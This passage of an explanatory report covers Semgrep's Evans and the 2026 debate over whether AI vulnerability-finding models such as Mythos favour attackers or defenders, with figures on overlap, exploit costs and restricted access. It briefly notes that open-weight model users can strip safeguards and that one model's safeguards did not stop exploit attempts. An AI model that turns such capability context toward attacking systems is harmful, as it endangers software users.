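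Evans's most ambitious idea is to have AI rewrite old software. In his April 2026 post for Semgrep, he borrowed the security researcher Brad Spengler's line that "you will not achieve security by removing bugs". He was excited about Mythos mainly because models might now be good enough to move whole projects into languages that rule out certain flaws. For example, C lets a program read past the end of a block of memory, while Rust prevents this except in code the programmer has marked as unsafe. But moving to Rust would not fix logic errors, such as the one that makes the refund function pay the customer twice.

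This is the least tested of his claims. His evidence was Mythos's score on SWE-bench, which measures how many reported problems a model can resolve in existing projects. He hadn't yet heard of a large C-to-Rust rewrite by LLMs, though he was sure that some existed or were coming. The *PatchBench* results give some reason for caution, because agents often changed a program's normal behaviour when they edited a small part of it, and a translation replaces every line. But a team that translates a program can run the original and the translation on millions of inputs and compare the results, while a team that patches an unknown flaw has no correct version to compare with.

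### What is left for people

In February 2025 Evans wanted to free security teams for "crafting secure guardrails and discovering novel vulnerabilities". By the April 2026 post he was less sure that finding vulnerabilities would remain a common job, and he predicted that human vulnerability research would become an "artisanal skillset". Machines would find "the 1000th Linux kernel 0-day", while people looked for new categories of attack like Spectre, which exploits the way processors guess what to do next.

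He expects plenty of other work. Semgrep argued in its March post that there would be many security problems if the cost of producing code approached zero, and called this good news for anyone seeking a job as a security engineer. But more problems don't necessarily mean more jobs. If vulnerabilities rise fivefold, as in the post's example, and tools let each engineer handle ten times as many, companies would need half as many engineers. In the same post, Semgrep promises customers "a highly effective virtual security engineer".

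Checking AI's work may be the job that people keep longest, but human checkers also make mistakes. Evans says that a senior researcher at Semgrep rejected a vulnerability that an LLM had found, because the exploit code didn't work, and the LLM then showed that the researcher was wrong. A working exploit can show that a vulnerability is real, but no single test can prove that a fix is complete. Shen and colleagues reviewed Codex's patches by hand and found that 7.1% of those that had passed every automated check left part of the underlying flaw in place. During the beta of CodeMender, Google's own patching agent, engineers review every patch by hand before sending it to a project, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec.

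## Does he think AI favours attackers or defenders?

Evans thinks AI favours attackers for now, but he has left open who will gain in the end. In February 2025, he hoped his company, Semgrep, could "tip the scales a bit towards defenders". In March 2026, Semgrep described security as "already tilted massively towards offense", and on 20 April Evans wrote in his essay on Mythos that the trend "favors offense". The hosts of The Application Security Podcast summed up his mid-2026 interview by saying he sees more opportunity than threat.

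These statements conflict less than they seem to. In the first, Evans described a hope about what Semgrep might achieve, and he assumed that attackers were ahead. The April statement was about the effect of better models at the time. The podcast summary covers the whole change in AppSec, and someone who sells defences can find plenty of opportunity in a trend that helps attackers. Evans gave no date by which defenders might catch up. In April he wrote that he didn't have enough information to say whether AI would eventually use up the supply of vulnerabilities.

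### The sampling argument

The March post explains why attackers have the advantage. Suppose some software contains 10,000 unknown vulnerabilities, and its owner and an attacker each spend $1 million and find 100 of them. Semgrep wrote that they won't find the same 100, so the attacker will always have a vulnerability that the owner doesn't know about.

If both sides search at random, the owner has found 1% of all the flaws and so, on average, one of the attacker's 100, leaving the attacker with 99. If the owner finds and fixes D flaws, the attacker is left with 100 × (1 − D/10,000) on average. To bring that below one, the owner has to fix more than 9,900. At the post's price of $10,000 per flaw, that would cost $99 million, and probably more, because the last flaws are the hardest to find. Even after 9,900 fixes, the attacker would have about a 64% chance of still having at least one unfixed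 flaw.

But if both sides use models that find the same flaws in the same order, the owner only has to search first.

| How the defenders search | Flaws they fix | Flaws left to the attacker, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with the attacker's budget | 100 | 99 |
| 100 teams at random, sharing their results | about 6,340 | about 37 |
| At random, until they have found 95% | 9,500 | 5 |
| At random, until they have found 99% | 9,900 | 1 |
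| In the same order as the attacker, but first | 100 | 0 |

The degree of overlap therefore matters more than the budget. The March post assumed there was almost none. In April Evans treated it as an open question. If everyone's models find exactly the same vulnerabilities, he reasoned, that's great for defenders, but if not, an attacker needs only one that the defenders missed. He wondered whether LLMs tend to find the same flaws, as human researchers do when they search the familiar places. He also wanted to know what share of AI-found vulnerabilities would prove to be duplicates after coordinated disclosure, in which finders report a flaw privately so maintainers can fix it before it becomes public.

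### Do different searchers find the same flaws?

Before LLMs, different people rarely found the same flaw independently. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by the US standards agency NIST, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Coordinated disclosure depends on rediscovery being rare, because finders commonly agree to keep a flaw secret for 90 days, called an embargo, on the assumption that nobody else will find it in the meantime.

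By spring 2026 that assumption was failing. In April Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, told a security mailing list that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. In May Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that Samba, a file-sharing program, receives more than one report for maybe a third of its valid security bugs. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, on the "enormous duplication" in reports to the kernel's security list. According to Lbath and colleagues, Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with an LLM as already public. In October, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks, and attackers began trying to exploit it before the embargo ended.

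These reports show that overlap has risen, but they can't be used directly in the March calculation. Many people search Linux and Samba, so each flaw has several chances of being reported again, and the total overstates how many flaws any two searchers have in common. Attackers don't report what they find. Even if a defender found a third of an attacker's 100 flaws, the attacker would still have 67.

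*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) answers Evans's question about clustering more directly. It collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 projects had fixed over 18 months, and had ten models search the code as it stood before the fixes. No model found more than 21% of those bugs, but most of the other bugs the models reported were real. The models tended to report similar kinds of bug, such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs. Even among bugs of the same type, runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes.

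So the models tend to find the same bugs as each other, and these differ from the bugs people find. The study covers all bugs, not just vulnerabilities. If the pattern holds for vulnerabilities too, a company that relies on human reviewers will miss many of the flaws an attacker's model finds, and can reduce that risk by running similar models itself.

The overlap is still far from complete. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave less advanced models files containing real vulnerabilities that AI had discovered earlier. The models could find most of these again, but no single run found most of them. There were 21 that every model found, 18 of them in JavaScript or PHP, and 11 that no model found, nine of them in C. Repeated scans found more, and splitting the same number of scans among different models found still more, because the models missed different flaws.

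Snyk, a Semgrep competitor, ran the same AI scans five times for *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026). Of the models' findings that Snyk's own scanner also reports, 85% appeared in all five runs. Nearly half of the models' other findings, some of which may be false alarms, appeared in only one run.

Easy web flaws therefore seem fairly close to the last row of the table, where going first is enough. For harder flaws, particularly in C, an attacker can still gain by using a different model or running it more often.

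### Why he took Mythos seriously

Evans wrote his April essay for Semgrep after friends asked what he made of Mythos. He answered four common dismissals.

The first was that humans could have found the same vulnerabilities. Evans replied that they hadn't. A flaw that has survived for 20 years is much harder to find than one introduced yesterday. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

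Other critics said that Anthropic had only spent a lot of money on a search that nobody else wanted to pay for. Anthropic said that finding a vulnerability and building an exploit in one project cost $20,000, not counting the time people spent on analysis. Evans doesn't trade in exploits, but he thought this was close to the market price and expected models to get cheaper while human labour became more expensive. He was more impressed by two researchers who had used existing models to find over 100 bugs in operating-system kernels in 30 days, at $4 per bug. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the $20,000 includes a finished exploit and the $4 doesn't.

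Evans has been right about prices so far. In April Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) for Mythos Preview. It now charges $8 for the stronger Mythos 5.2. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), a DeepSeek model found bugs for as little as $11 each.

The third dismissal was that cheaper models could find Mythos's vulnerabilities too. Vendors had shown this by giving the models the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw. Evans objected that such a test doesn't measure false positives or show whether the method works elsewhere. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) supports him. Models had three attempts at each of six bugs linked to Mythos and had to identify the location, cause, trigger and likely impact. GPT-5.5 found three of the bugs, succeeding in 5 of 18 attempts,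 and Claude Opus 4.7 found one, succeeding in one attempt. The *HoF-Bench* results weaken his reply somewhat, since an attacker can make many attempts.

Finally, some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating the number of vulnerabilities. Evans pointed out that Anthropic had published cryptographic fingerprints of the undisclosed flaws, which will let outsiders check later that it hasn't changed the descriptions. He had also spoken to people with early access. The essay didn't mention that Semgrep itself had early access, which the company revealed in *Shift Right?* (September 2026). Outside evidence now supports him on this point. According to Lbath and colleagues, independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed.

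Evans thought that Mythos's biggest advance was in writing exploits, partly because a working exploit proves that a vulnerability is real. People who check only the reports with working exploits waste no time on hallucinations, even if the model hallucinates as often as before. Suppose a model reports 1,000 vulnerabilities, of which 50 are real, and can write working exploits for 30 of the real ones. Someone who checks only those 30 will avoid the 950 false alarms but miss 20 real flaws.

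A failed exploit, however, doesn't show that the code is safe. Some flaws are also hard to test. In Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan give the example of cloud platforms with thousands of interacting services, where flaws are hard to reproduce reliably. A working exploit also helps attackers more than defenders, who still have to write a fix and get users to install it.

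### What defenders have on their side

Schneier, though, argues in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security) that AI is even more valuable for defence than for attack, because a defender who patches a flaw denies it to attackers forever. The patch also protects everyone who installs it from any attacker who might have found the same flaw.

Defenders can also give their models the source code, which makes flaws easier to find. Semgrep's September post, by a colleague of Evans, adds that defenders know their own threat model and deployment history. But it warns that attackers get the same models at the same price, and that an attacker needs only one good run while a company needs a good run on all its code every day.

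Source access gives defenders no advantage in open-source software, because attackers have the code too. Evans reported that Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, stopped publishing its code for fear of AI-driven attacks, shortly after Semgrep reported some security issues to the company. Hiding the code may not help much, since three open-weight models each found 13 to 19 bugs in compiled programs in the Windows test.

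Public records suggest that defenders have benefited from knowing and controlling their own code. In the first ten months of 2026, companies and projects published 2.8 times as many CVE records (public entries for known vulnerabilities) for their own software as a year earlier, while outside researchers and bug bounty programmes published 1.6 times as many. Lbath and colleagues, who counted the records, infer that code owners have gained the most from AI so far, although few records name the tool that found the flaw.

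A more optimistic argument is that vulnerabilities are finite. Aas (2026), a co-founder of the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt, guessed in July that well-resourced projects might remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of the year. In the March example, that would leave the attacker with 5 flaws instead of 99. But Aas expected most projects to lack the money or motivation to do this, and thought attacking them would become trivial.

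Evans is less sure that the supply of vulnerabilities will run low. He thinks they are so dense that nobody is close to finding them all, even in the Linux kernel. But he expects each new technique to find fewer over time. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, lost its effect much faster than he had expected. If LLMs search for flaws in similar ways, their results may fall off in the same way. If they don't, companies will have to spend much more to find flaws before attackers do, as Google did when it paid for large-scale fuzzing of open-source software.

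The monthly number of CVE records rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October, with no sign of a fall. Among the flaws Lbath and colleagues could date, reports of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent as in 2025. This doesn't refute Aas, because a project clearing out its old flaws will report many of them before the number drops.

Attackers may not need any of these flaws. Elze (2026) complains in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* that the excitement over zero-days distracts from how most break-ins happen: criminals steal passwords, trick employees or use known flaws that nobody has patched. Many vulnerabilities are also out of an attacker's reach or too difficult to use, so only a few of the 99 flaws in the March example may matter. But Elze agrees with Evans that slow patching is more dangerous when exploits can be written faster.

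The available attack data don't yet show the offensive advantage that Evans described. Lbath and colleagues looked at vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication. The median delay before listing has stayed between 2 and 5 days every year since 2022. The researchers can't tell whether defenders are keeping up, attackers aren't using AI on a large scale, or the list doesn't capture what attackers do with it.

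Schneier and Raghavan expect defence to win "eventually, probably", after possibly a few years of constant hacks. They are most hopeful about phones, browsers and major internet services, which their makers can update quickly, and most worried about cars, industrial equipment and household devices that rarely get updates. Their forecast is compatible with Evans's April view, but he didn't commit to predicting that defence would eventually win.

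### How much time did restricted access buy?

Evans was glad that Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to their most capable models "for now". How much this head start helps defenders depends on whether different models find the same flaws. If they do, defenders can fix those flaws before attackers get the tools; otherwise, the delay mostly postpones the attacks. Evans's company, Semgrep, also benefits. It has early access to Mythos and a grant from OpenAI's programme for trusted cyber defenders, and on 17 April it recommended its own Multimodal to customers who couldn't use Mythos.

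Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations. It has since widened access several times, and in October it introduced a three-tier programme that security teams can apply to join. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use the current version. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work.

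Open-weight models have no such gate, and their users can remove the safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025.

Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came out that month. It scored higher than GLM 5.2, the previous open-weight leader, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But it did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits.

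GLM 5.3 closed most of that gap in August. In Anthropic's comparison, which Lbath and colleagues cite, it produced complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. So about four months after Anthropic restricted April's Mythos, anyone could download a model that wrote exploits roughly as well. The newest Mythos is considerably stronger, so open models have caught up with the version Evans wrote about but not with the current one.

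Four months is enough time to fix many vulnerabilities, so Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes too far in arguing that restriction no longer makes sense. The owners of some large projects used the time well, and three vendors shipped fixes for their own code at many times their earlier rate. Outside maintainers were much slower. By November, Anthropic had sent them 5,087 vulnerability reports, and they had fixed 629 of the flaws, or about 12%.
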